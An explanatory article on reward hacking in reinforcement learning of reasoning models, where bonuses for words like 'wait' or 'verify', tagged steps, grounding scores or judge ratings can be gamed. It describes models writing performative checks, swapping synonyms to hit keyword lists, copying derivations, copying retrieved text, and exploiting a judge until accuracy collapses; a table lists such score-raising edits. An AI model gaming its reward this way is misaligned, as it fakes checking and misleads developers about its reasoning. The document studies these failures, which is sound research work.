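# Gaming of Rewards for Reflection Keywords and Verification Steps

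## Why developers reward visible checking

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words of it, before it gives an answer. Much of that working looks like checking. The model states a result, writes "wait" or "let me verify", and goes over the result again. In 2025 some research groups began to reward this directly by giving a response extra points during training if it contained such words or passages that look like verification. The weakness of this approach is that a model can write "let me verify" without verifying anything. The developers still had reasons for it, which are easier to judge with an understanding of the training method.

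### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, a rule scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the better attempts more likely. The simplest rule is an outcome reward, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the quality of the working.

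A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it for its R1 models. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure, the developers sampled 16 responses to each question, scored them by rule, and turned each score into a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

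Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean over all $G$ responses, a convention that *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training several language-model agents together, states in full. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also limits how far one update can move the model and often penalizes drift from a reference copy of it.

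If a model gives four responses to one question and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Under the GRPO scheme in *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a response receives that response's advantage, whether or not it helped produce the answer. If only one of four responses is right and it contains the word "wait", training with an outcome reward pushes "wait" up by 1.73 in that response, even if the word led to nothing. If one of the wrong responses also contains it, training pushes it down by 0.58 there, and the net push is upward. If all four responses contain it, the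 pushes cancel. Roughly, then, an outcome reward makes a word more likely when it appears more often in right responses than in wrong responses to the same question.

A reflection marker is a word, phrase or tag that people take as a sign that the model is checking or reconsidering. The standard example is "Wait", which *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) reports is the most common marker across the DeepSeek-R1 series. A marker bonus is a reward term that rises with the presence, count or density of reflection markers, or with the number of verification steps. A verification step is a passage that re-derives a result, substitutes it back or tests it in some other way. Developers add the bonus to the outcome reward, and the sum is $r_i$ in the formula above.

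Any such addition risks reward hacking, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as a model exploiting flaws or biases in the reward function so that it scores highly without serving the intent behind the reward. DeepSeek saw this with a learned reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. For mathematics and code, the company stayed with rules that test the answer because it considered learned reward models too easy to exploit at scale. A rule that counts words is just as mechanical as one that tests an answer, but its score is less closely tied to whether the answer is right.

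### Checking words spread as accuracy rose

The case for rewarding reflection markers began with the observation that they became more common in training even without a reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and working placed in the right part of the output. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same run, its use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "verify", "check" and "mistake", increased five- to sevenfold. Halfway through an equation, an intermediate version of the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The phrase "aha moment" caught on, and people interpreted the growing use of such words as reasoning that had emerged by itself.

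That curve shows a count, and the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so one would expect more of almost any word. The sharp rise of "wait" came after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy then jumped. The rise may be partly due to that change.

STILL-3-Zero-32B provides a second such curve, and it is more relevant here because its developers later tried a marker bonus. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that had only been pre-trained, sampling 16 responses per question from a pool of 90,000 problems. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 2.08% to 37.08%, and responses grew longer from a start of about 500 tokens. The group also tracked the share of keywords associated with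 self-verification ("verify", "double check", "confirm"), self-reflection ("however", "reflect", "wait") and self-correction ("correct", "revise", "adjust"). This share was about 0.1 before training began and grew during training.

So the markers were there from the start, and training amplified them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 math questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and also found "wait", "aha" and "verify the problem" already in its output. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but more reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

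The keyword lists also include words such as "however" and "correct", which are ordinary in a mathematical solution and which a model will use more if it writes fuller solutions. Chen and colleagues recommend a detailed prompt that asks for phrases such as "Wait" and "double check". If the 32B run followed that recommendation, some of its markers appeared because the prompt asked for them.

A sample response from STILL-3-Zero-32B shows that a model can write "Let's double-check" and then check almost nothing. The problem asks for the smallest positive $a$ for which every root of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ is real. In the abridged response that Chen and colleagues print, the model finds $a = 3$ from the case of three negative roots and drops the case of one negative and two positive roots as too complex. After writing "Let's double-check", it concludes that other choices would give a value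 "not necessarily smaller than 3", which doesn't rule out a smaller value. A real check would have been short. When $a$ is positive, every coefficient is positive, so the equation has no positive roots and the dropped case cannot occur. Because the answer, 3, is correct, the outcome reward would be 1, and the words "double-check" would be rewarded along with the rest of the response. This passage is very nearly a performative check, which is text that has the form of a check but tests nothing.

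The strongest evidence against the idea that reflection markers cause the gains comes from a more recent paper. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began from base models that almost never used "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the word remained rare. One of those runs, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base as STILL-3-Zero-32B. Its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the gain is inflated because the base model does badly under that run's prompt template. "Wait" occurred 4 times in about 2.4 million sampled tokens, and other openers such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it.

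This does not contradict the STILL-3 curve, because Chen and colleagues counted words like "verify" and "however", which can spread in a model that hardly ever writes "wait". But it does show that accuracy can rise a lot without "wait", the most famous marker. When the base model already used "wait", results varied by recipe and by test. The released recipe for OLMo-3, an open model, raised its rate on MATH-500 from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens, whereas a plainer GRPO recipe from the same base did not multiply it. With the released recipe, the rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the much harder AIME 2024. The larger rise on easier problems is odd if "wait" marks needed checks.

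Checking can still be useful, as one experiment suggests. Zhu and colleagues compared a model's internal activations just before it wrote "wait" with its activations at similar points where no reflection followed. They used the difference as a direction in activation space that they could strengthen or weaken while the model worked. Strengthening it raised accuracy by up to 12% on some benchmarks. Because they intervened on the activations, this is better evidence of causation than any training curve. Weakening it cut output length by more than 32% without a significant loss of performance, so much of the reflection contributed little. However, the experiment changed the internal state that leads up to "wait", so it doesn't show that rewarding the word itself, as a marker bonus does, would improve accuracy.

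### Rewards for short answers can remove checks

Another reason for a marker bonus is defensive. Long working costs time and money, so developers often add a reward for brevity. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, worked with one that the developers of an earlier model, Kimi K1.5, had used. It compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

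A correct response earns $\lambda$ on top of its outcome reward. A wrong response earns $\lambda$ or 0.5, whichever is smaller.

Under this rule, a check has to raise the chance of a right answer enough to make up for its length. Suppose the shortest response in a group has 1,000 tokens and the longest has 2,000. A 1,000-token response earns a total of 2 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. Adding a 500-token check to the end changes those rewards to 1.5 and 0.5. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer without the check and $q$ the chance with it. The expected rewards are then $0.5 + 1.5p$ without the check and $0.5 + q$ with it, so the check raises the expected reward only when $q$ is greater than $1.5p$. At $p = 0.3$, a check that lifts the chance to 0.5 is worth its length. When $p$ is above two thirds, no check can raise the expected reward, because $q$ would have to exceed 1.

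Checks should therefore vanish from easy problems first and survive on hard ones, and that is roughly what happened. After Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward, markers on grade-school problems fell from about one per 105 tokens to one per 814, while the model largely kept them on AIME problems. Accuracy on the grade-school problems also fell. In one response they print, the model plans in about a hundred tokens, makes an error and never rechecks its work. As part of their remedy, they penalized responses with unusually few markers to preserve a habit the model already had, which is a more modest aim than making it check more than before.

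Chen and colleagues worried that an outcome reward might teach a model to write short responses, even without a length term. In existing reasoning models, they found that correct responses were much shorter than incorrect ones. On AIME 2024, for example, correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about 8,100 tokens, and incorrect ones 14,700. These averages overstate the risk. Hard problems take longer and fail more often, but GRPO compares only responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. Chen and colleagues still tried several ways to encourage longer reasoning, including a capped reward for keywords such as "wait" and "verify".

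### From a correlation to a reward

Even if responses with more markers of checking are correct more often, it does not follow that rewarding those markers will produce more correct answers.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this gap precisely in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal across the situations and actions that a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to cut total commuting time, and average speed looks like a fair proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. When they trained the automated cars to maximise average speed,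 the cars moved away from ordinary driving, the correlation broke down, and commutes were worse than under the base policy.

For a marker bonus, the base policy is the model as shaped by outcome rewards, and the proxy is the number of markers. Under an outcome reward, training makes "wait" less likely wherever it appears in a wrong response and other responses to the same prompt were right. This partly explains why the word is tied to useful checking, though only loosely, as the "double-check" above suggests. A bonus weakens that link further. Two correct responses might have identical working, except that one ends with "Wait, let me verify. Yes, that is right." An outcome reward scores them the same, but any uncapped bonus on "wait" or "verify" gives the padded response a higher reward and therefore a higher advantage, so training makes it more likely. The same holds for two wrong responses.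 Data from before the bonus can't be used to predict how many of these padded responses a model will write afterward, because until then they earned no extra reward.

The STILL-3 bonus did not reward exactly the same words that were plotted on the curve. It counted "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", and only three of these appear among the examples Chen and colleagues give for their keyword categories. They capped the bonus so that the model would not learn merely to produce keywords. They also concluded from their experiments that longer responses are a result of better performance, not its cause, and the same may be true of reflection keywords.

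Whether a model has hacked its reward depends on the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues require the true reward to fall below what the base policy achieved. If the true reward is accuracy, a model that repeatedly writes "wait" without checking anything, but answers as well as before, has not hacked its reward under their definition. It has under the wider definition in *DeepSeek-R1*, because the developers meant to reward checking but rewarded the word instead. The wider definition suits marker bonuses better, as long as one also checks whether accuracy fell.

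## Rewards that count checking words

Word counts are the easiest marker bonuses to compute, because a program can count words instantly, whereas judging whether a passage tested anything takes a person or another model. The formula determines how much reward each word adds relative to a correct answer, and when more words stop adding any. Chen and colleagues rewarded up to 20 keywords per response, while Deng and colleagues only penalized responses with unusually few.

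### A capped count of five words

Chen and colleagues add their bonus to a correctness score:

$$R_i = C_i + \frac{\min(A_i, 20)}{20}$$

$C_i$ is +1 if response $i$ is correct and −1 if it is wrong. $A_i$ is the number of times the response contains "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". Each of the first 20 occurrences adds 0.05 to the reward, and later ones add nothing.

A correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, and the keywords can add at most 1. A wrong response full of keywords scores 0, while a correct response without any scores 1, so the bonus can never lift a wrong response above a correct one. But it can affect the ranking among correct responses and among wrong ones. If all the responses to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only by the number of keywords.

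The group compared this bonus with four other ways of encouraging longer reasoning. One was a length reward, which replaces the keyword term with the response's length divided by the length of the context window. The remaining methods don't add anything to the reward and instead change what the model learns from:

- **Question selection** uses only questions where the correct responses are longer on average than the wrong ones.
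- **Response selection** looks for questions where the longest correct response is longer than the shortest wrong one, and trains on those two responses.
- **Overlength masking** leaves out responses that reach the length limit before finishing. Chen and colleagues reasoned that such a response is not necessarily wrong, so it should not count as a failure.

The comparison is one of the group's experiments on fine-tuned models, but the paper does not name the model. It plots accuracy on the training problems, average response length and completion ratio (the share of responses that finish before the length limit). It gives no table of final scores and no accuracy on a separate test set, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

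All five methods made responses longer as training went on. The length reward lengthened them most, while overlength masking had a fairly small effect. Chen and colleagues read samples and found that the completion ratio tended to fall as responses grew. More questions then went unanswered, which lowered accuracy. Every method except the keyword bonus reduced accuracy.

The reason may be that a model has to write far less to earn the keyword bonus than the length bonus. Both run from 0 to 1. With a window of 20,000 tokens, the largest the group used for STILL-3-Zero-32B, a model has to write 1,000 more tokens to gain 0.05 under the length reward, but only one more keyword under the keyword bonus. It can earn the whole keyword bonus with 20 keywords and still have room to finish, but it would have to fill the window to earn the whole length bonus. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation,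 that the keyword bonus encourages reasoning actions rather than length itself.

Alternatively, the bonus may have had little effect because most responses already earned all of it. Deng and colleagues counted a similar set of four words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output and found one about every 98 tokens. At that rate, a response reaches the cap of 20 after about 2,000 tokens. If the model in the STILL-3 comparison used keywords at the same rate, most of its longer responses were at the cap before training began. Training compares responses with each other, so a bonus that they all receive in full cancels out. Chen and colleagues do not report how the number of keywords changed during the run, so we can't tell whether the model added keywords without doing any harm or had almost no reason to add them.

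Chen and colleagues warn that language models can exploit rewards meant to encourage longer responses and more complex reasoning behaviour, and they conclude that longer reasoning should come from the model's own exploration. Their experiments support this for length but not for keywords, because the keyword run was the one that escaped the damage. They do not report seeing a model learn only to produce keywords, which the cap was meant to prevent.

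They also do not show that the bonus helped. Their small reasoning model, STILL-3-1.5B, improved from 28.67% to 39.33% on AIME 2024 while its responses became slightly shorter, but the training settings they list for it include no keyword bonus.

### A floor under marker density

Deng and colleagues countered the loss of markers on easy problems with a penalty that only applies below a threshold:

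$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0,\ \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

$D$ is the number of markers ("wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but") in a response divided by its number of tokens. Markers that occur close together count as one, so a model can't raise its score by writing "wait, wait, wait". $D_{0.2}$ is the 20th percentile of $D$ across responses in the training data, which was one marker per 225 tokens.

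A 4,500-token response needs 20 markers to reach the floor. It gets 0 with either 20 or 60 markers, and −1 with none. With 10, its density is half the floor, so it gets −0.5. A model could remove that −0.5 penalty by adding ten well-spaced markers, or by keeping its ten and cutting the response to 2,250 tokens, which would also raise the length reward.

Deng and colleagues also changed the length reward at the same time, but only so that a wrong response no longer earns anything for being short. Under the combined reward, a correct response that is the longest in its group and has no markers gets 1 for the answer, 0 for length and −1 for reflection. Its total is 0, the same as for a wrong response with enough markers. So in the extreme case, missing keywords can cancel the whole reward for a correct answer, which can't happen with the STILL-3 bonus.

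They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 30,000 math questions, with four responses per question and a limit of 8,000 tokens. Training took 80 hours on three graphics processors with or without the keyword term. They then tested the models on five sets of problems, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and allowed up to 16,000 tokens per response. The table gives averages over the five sets. "Accuracy" in the first column means the outcome reward, and a dash means the paper gives no marker density for that version.

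| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used (% of original) | Tokens between markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 80.39 | 100 | 98 |
| Accuracy only | 81.24 | 102.09 | 95 |
| Accuracy + earlier length reward | 76.88 | 57.23 | 255 |
| Accuracy + refined length reward | 77.38 | 50.87 | — |
| Accuracy + earlier length reward + density floor | 81.64 | 83.98 | — |
| Accuracy + refined length reward + density floor | 82.13 | 71.77 | 110 |

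The earlier length reward on its own cut token use by more than 40% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. When combined with the floor, the refined length reward cut token use by 28% and raised accuracy by 1.7 points over the original model.

The middle rows show that nearly all of the accuracy gain over the earlier length reward came from the floor, which added about 4.8 points with either length reward. Refining the length reward added only about 0.5 points, with or without the floor. The floor also made responses longer, by 27% of the original length with the earlier length reward and by 21% with the refined one. The refined length reward offset some of this increase.

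Training on accuracy alone brought the model to 81.24%, so the best version is only 0.9 points better than one with no keyword term. The floor mainly helped by letting the model write shorter responses without the loss of accuracy that the length reward caused on its own.

The model did not appear to stuff its responses with keywords. After training with the floor, it wrote a marker every 110 tokens, slightly less often than the original model and about twice as often as the floor required. On GSM8K, the refined length reward alone had reduced responses to about 390 tokens. At that length, two well-spaced markers would have met the floor, but responses averaged 880 tokens with the floor in place. Perhaps the model did not learn to write short responses with just two markers because its ordinary, longer responses already had enough markers, so training could reinforce them from the start.

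It is less clear that the markers account for the accuracy. With the refined length reward in both versions, the floor added 6.7 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH-500 and 12.5 on Gaokao23, a set of translated questions from the 2023 Chinese college entrance exam. It added less than a point on each of the two hardest sets. This roughly fits the idea that the floor restored checks on easier problems. But the average of 255 tokens between markers under the earlier length reward comes mostly from GSM8K, where markers had almost disappeared. On Gaokao23, that reward increased the gap only from 91 tokens to 115, yet accuracy fell by 9.6 points, compared with 5.7 on GSM8K. Something other than the loss of markers must have contributed, and the shorter working is an obvious candidate. If so, the floor restored some ordinary working along with the markers.

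Some of the text it preserved was also unnecessary. Using a larger model to cut the floor-trained model's responses after the first answer removed 19% of their tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Deng and colleagues also tested looser and stricter floors while keeping the earlier length reward. With a looser floor of one marker per 299 tokens, accuracy was 80.82% and token use was 80% of the original. With a stricter floor of one per 157 tokens, accuracy was 80.97% and token use was 97% of the original. The standard floor had slightly higher accuracy than both, at 81.64%. These differences in accuracy are small, but they don't support the idea that more markers are better. Deng and colleagues conclude that the reward works by discouraging responses without reflection, not by encouraging reflection without limit.

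### A reflection reward without a stated rule

Deng and colleagues could attribute the gain to the floor because they trained versions with and without it under the same conditions. A later attempt to reward reflection lacks this comparison. In *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang (2026) added a reflection reward to rewards for accuracy and format and trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialized for mathematics. The reflection reward is based on four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. The paper doesn't say whether the reward measures these habits by counting keywords, looking for a particular format or in some other way.

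The larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 73.8%. Wang credits the reflection reward with 4.4 points of the gain because Open R1, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, had reported 69.4% with only accuracy and format rewards. But a different team ran Open R1, and any other difference between the two runs could explain the gap. Wang also applied the reflection reward to a version of the same model that had first been trained on worked solutions, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 66.2% to 57.6%. Wang attributes the drop to the smaller dataset in the reinforcement-learning stage.

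The reflection reward rose steadily during training in both models, and Wang treats this as evidence that the reward is essential to the improvement in reasoning. But training is supposed to increase whatever earns a reward, so the curve would also rise if the models had only learned to write text that the rule scores highly.

### Edits that raise the score

A keyword score can depend on whether markers are present, how many there are, or how densely they occur. For each version, the table lists changes that raise the score without changing the reasoning.

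| Score | What raises it without new reasoning | When this stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of any marker | Adding one marker | After the first marker |
| Count | Adding markers, or replacing other words with listed ones | At the length limit |
| Capped count | The same edits | At the cap |
| Density | The same edits, or cutting text that has no markers | When little but markers remains |
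| Density floor | The same edits as for density | At the floor |

Replacing words is the easiest edit because it doesn't make the response longer. A model can write "but" instead of "yet", or "verify" instead of "confirm". Suppose a 900-token solution has two well-spaced markers that are on both keyword lists. It earns 0.1 from the STILL-3 bonus and −0.5 from the density floor. If the model changes two distant uses of "yet" to "but", the STILL-3 bonus rises to 0.2 and the floor penalty disappears, even though the argument is the same.

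After that, additional keywords earn nothing more from the density floor but can still earn up to 0.8 from the STILL-3 bonus. Earning the full bonus would take a keyword every 45 tokens in the 900-token solution, but only every 450 tokens in a 9,000-token solution. The capped count therefore puts the most pressure on short solutions, which usually answer easy problems, where a check is least likely to find anything. The density floor scales with length, requiring 4 markers in 900 tokens and 40 in 9,000.

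The phrase "But wait, let me verify" contains three STILL-3 keywords and earns 0.15 if the total stays below the cap. Under the cluster rule that Deng and colleagues use, the phrase counts once, but a model can get around this by spreading the same words over three paragraphs.

Neither design has a correctness gate, a rule that gives a behaviour bonus only when the final answer is correct. These edits therefore raise the reward for wrong responses too. A gate would prevent that, but correct responses could still get points for empty phrases.

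### What keyword lists catch and miss

All of these scores also depend on the word list, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. Zhu and colleagues label a response as reflective if it contains at least one of 17 terms. These are "wait", several spellings of words such as "recheck", "rethink" and "reconsider", and phrases such as "try again". Their list omits "but", "however" and "verify", three of the five words that earn the STILL-3 bonus.

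When Zhu and colleagues applied the list to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflection instances they detected. That percentage covers only reflections the list can find, and the list omits "let me double-check" and "I might have made a mistake", which they themselves mention as phrases that signal reflection. Still, for this model the list detects little besides "wait", so a bonus based on it would mostly reward that word. If the model switched to "hold on", it would seem to have nearly stopped reflecting.

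The same list can flag text for superficial reasons. Zhu and colleagues give an example of reflection that appeared without any reasoning training, in a response from a Qwen2.5 model that had only been pre-trained. One step is titled "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", and the detector flags that heading whatever the step contains. The problem asks for the first term of a sequence, and the response ends with 2, although the correct answer is 504.

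Kou and colleagues ran several earlier detectors to compare them, and the differences are large. The ten words that DeepSeek counted include "retry" and "evaluate". Open-Reasoner-Zero uses five case-sensitive patterns. SimpleRL-Zoo, another set of training experiments, uses seven keywords and also prompts a second model to identify the behaviour. SELFDOUBT, a monitor that compares the number of hedging words with the number of verifying words, doesn't have "wait" on its published list, although that word accounts for nearly all of another detector's matches. The same response could therefore earn a large bonus under one list and none under another.

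There is a case for fixed lists. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses one for the opposite purpose, to penalize excessive reflection. The researchers drew the list from the outputs of two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, then tested whether it would transfer by finding the most frequent reflection words in three other models, one of them built for finance. "Wait", "but", "check", "maybe", "hmm" and "alternative" appeared for all three. The researchers take this as a sign that the list captures universal reflection behaviour. The overlap does show that current reasoning models share a vocabulary, which makes it practical to use one list for several of them, but not that each use of a word marks a check, since "but" and "maybe" have many other uses in a mathematical argument.

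A model can also check its work without any of these words. Suppose it has solved $x^2 - 2x - 3 = 0$ and writes, "Substituting $x = 3$ gives $9 - 6 - 3 = 0$." This sentence verifies the solution, but it contains nothing from the STILL-3 list, the density-floor list or the 17 terms that Zhu and colleagues use. A sentence such as "But 3 is positive" earns credit under the STILL-3 list even though it doesn't test the solution.

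*OPERA* (2026) deals with the idle "but" by counting a step with a listed keyword only if the step also makes the reference answer more probable. The substitution would still earn no reward, because it contains no listed keyword.

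## Rewards for verification steps and judged thoroughness

Developers can avoid the gaps in a keyword list by rewarding the check itself instead of the words near it. To detect these checks, they have used labels that the model puts on its own steps, records of its tool calls, and a second language model that reads and grades its reasoning.

### Tagged and counted steps

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained agents, models that act in an environment over many turns, to tag their steps as planning, exploration or reflection. Fixed rules reward actions that help solve the task, and training combines these rewards with the outcome reward. The paper tested the agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, text simulations of household chores and school science experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest unseen tasks, and the trained agents took fewer redundant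 actions and recovered better from errors.

A tag on its own is no better than a keyword, since a model can open a reflection passage as easily as it can write "wait". In an agent task, however, the environment responds to what the agent does next. If an agent fails to open a drawer, writes a tagged reflection and then tries the same drawer in the same way, a program can detect that nothing changed. But if the agent tries something better, the program can't tell whether the reflection was the reason. In a mathematical solution, only more text follows a tagged reflection, so a rule has much less to check. The 83.6% is a result for the whole scheme, so it doesn't show how much the reflection reward contributed.

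The simplest reward for verification would give a fixed bonus each time the model re-derives its answer. No published recipe seems to do this. The closest is probably Wang's reflection reward, which names verification as one of its four habits but has no stated rule. Earning a bonus for each re-derivation would take more tokens than earning a keyword bonus, but the model could still do it by copying. For example, a model that has factored $x^2 - 2x - 3$ and arrived at 3 could write the same factorization again, and this would count as a second derivation that agrees with the first. Counting derivations doesn't test whether they are independent, and a copy repeats any mistake in the original. These conclusions come from reasoning about the reward, not from a training run.

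Tool calls are harder to fake because they leave a record outside the model's own text. If a model runs a short program to test $x = 3$, the log records that the program ran and what it printed, but not whether the model would have changed its answer if the output had been different. A bonus for each call would also reward running the same program twice.

### A search agent and its grounding reward

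A detailed account of a behaviour reward going wrong comes from web-style search, not mathematics. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about the author's own training runs, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching a fixed index of Wikipedia. Verma wanted the model to look things up instead of answering from memory, and built a reward with five parts:

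$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M$$

$F_1$ measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, so a partly right answer earns partial credit. $G$ is a grounding score, which compares the words of the answer with the passages the model retrieved. The other three terms penalize many searches ($C$), near-duplicate queries ($D$) and malformed tool calls ($M$). Each $w$ is a weight.

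Grounding is the only behaviour here that earns points rather than just avoiding a loss. It most resembles a bonus for checking, because it rewards an answer for appearing to rest on evidence. But the rule only measures overlap, so under this formula a wrong answer copied from an irrelevant passage can overlap with it perfectly and earn the grounding points.

At step 500, exact match (the share of answers identical to a reference) averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, with roughly one search per question. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, and responses continued until the length limit cut them off. Verma suspected that the limit was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that the form of the reward caused the problem and that different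 weights would only have shifted it.

Some of this account is inconsistent. Verma writes that the model learned to "search a lot" for behaviour points, yet the reward penalized searches and the model was making about one. The figures would better fit a simpler habit of searching once and copying something from the results. Verma also dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, although it was already present at step 1,000. Verma doesn't say how many test questions the two averages are based on. Early tests in the project used about 36 questions per data set, and with six sets of that size, a fall of seven points could be chance. The later collapse is harder to dismiss as chance, although Verma gives no exact-match figure for it.

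### Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was a correctness gate. In place of a plain sum, the new reward multiplies the behaviour terms by a factor that depends on the answer:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$B$ is the grounding score minus the three weighted penalties. The factor in front of it is 0 when the answer has no overlap with the reference, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when the answer is fully right. If $B$ is 0.4, the plain sum gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.4 and a right one 1.4. With the factor, those rewards become 0 and about 1.29. Verma preferred this gradual factor to a switch between 0 and 1 because it still gives an almost correct answer some reward for being grounded.

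The gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus, so an answer with no overlap gets no penalty, however many searches the model wasted. And if a task is so hard that nearly every answer scores 0, the model learns almost nothing from the behaviour terms. Verma warns of this second problem and suggests first training the model on worked examples or giving more partial credit.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped once the gate was in place, but a later comparison makes the gate look less decisive. When Verma trained with the plain sum again, the run did worse and declined, but it didn't collapse. The finished setup also used Clip-Cov, a method that restricts updates on the tokens where the model is becoming overconfident fastest, which may have prevented the ungated run from collapsing. Verma interprets the comparison as showing that the gate improves training but isn't needed to prevent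 collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ungated sum caused the collapse.

It is unclear from the final scores how much the gate helped. Two tests of the same model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them. In another comparison, the model beat the 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, a published search agent, on two of six data sets but had a lower average, 28.2% against 33.9%. Two of the scores in that comparison match those Verma reports for an earlier run that tested a new description of the search tool, so the comparison may not measure the effect of the gated reward.

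Verma also tried the opposite, removing every behaviour term and rewarding only $F_1$. The model then issued many redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600 after it collapsed. Verma suggests that an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so searching increases unless something penalises it. This is plausible, but Verma gives no search counts for the run and paused a separate experiment, which removed only the search penalty, at about step 250. The run does suggest that rewarding only the answer may not prevent a model from performing steps that serve no purpose.

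These runs are evidence about visible checking in mathematics only by analogy. They are one author's experiments on searching and citing, and a search can give the model a fact it lacked, which re-deriving a sum can't do.

### A judge's score for rigour

A language model judge can read the whole solution, so it can notice invalid steps and recognize a substitution even when no keyword marks it. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to distinguish between correct responses, which an outcome reward treats alike. Another aim was to continue training on questions where every response is correct. With an outcome reward alone, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that carried no training signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

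Their judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the problem, a reference solution and the response. It gave 1 for completely correct and clearly shown working, 0.5 for working with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal flaws. The judge's instructions do not mention verification.

When the judge's score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. From step 300, responses grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's score climbed to its maximum. The judge gave these high scores even though it had a reference solution for every training problem. Tan and colleagues think the judge sometimes gave points to long wrong responses, and that comparing responses within a group turned those points into positive advantages. On one hard number theory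 problem, all three sampled responses began with real work on the problem, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and ended with its answer, 2.

Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome reward is a simple gate, because a wrong response then gets 0. It prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, hardly above the 46.3% from the outcome reward alone. In groups with both right and wrong responses, the gap between right and wrong swamps the differences in the judge's scores. Tan and colleagues therefore compute two advantages and add them:

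$$A_i = A_{\text{out},i} + A_{\text{proc},i}$$

The first is the usual group-relative advantage from the outcome reward. The second compares a correct response's judge score with those of the other correct responses in its group, using the mean and standard deviation of only the correct responses' scores. It is 0 for wrong responses, and for all responses when fewer than two are correct.

Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct, and the judge gives one of them 1 and the other seven 0.5. The outcome part is 0 for all eight. The judge's part is about +2.65 for the favoured response and −0.38 for each of the others. If the favoured response scored higher because it included a line of checking, training strongly reinforces that line, even though the other seven responses were correct without it.

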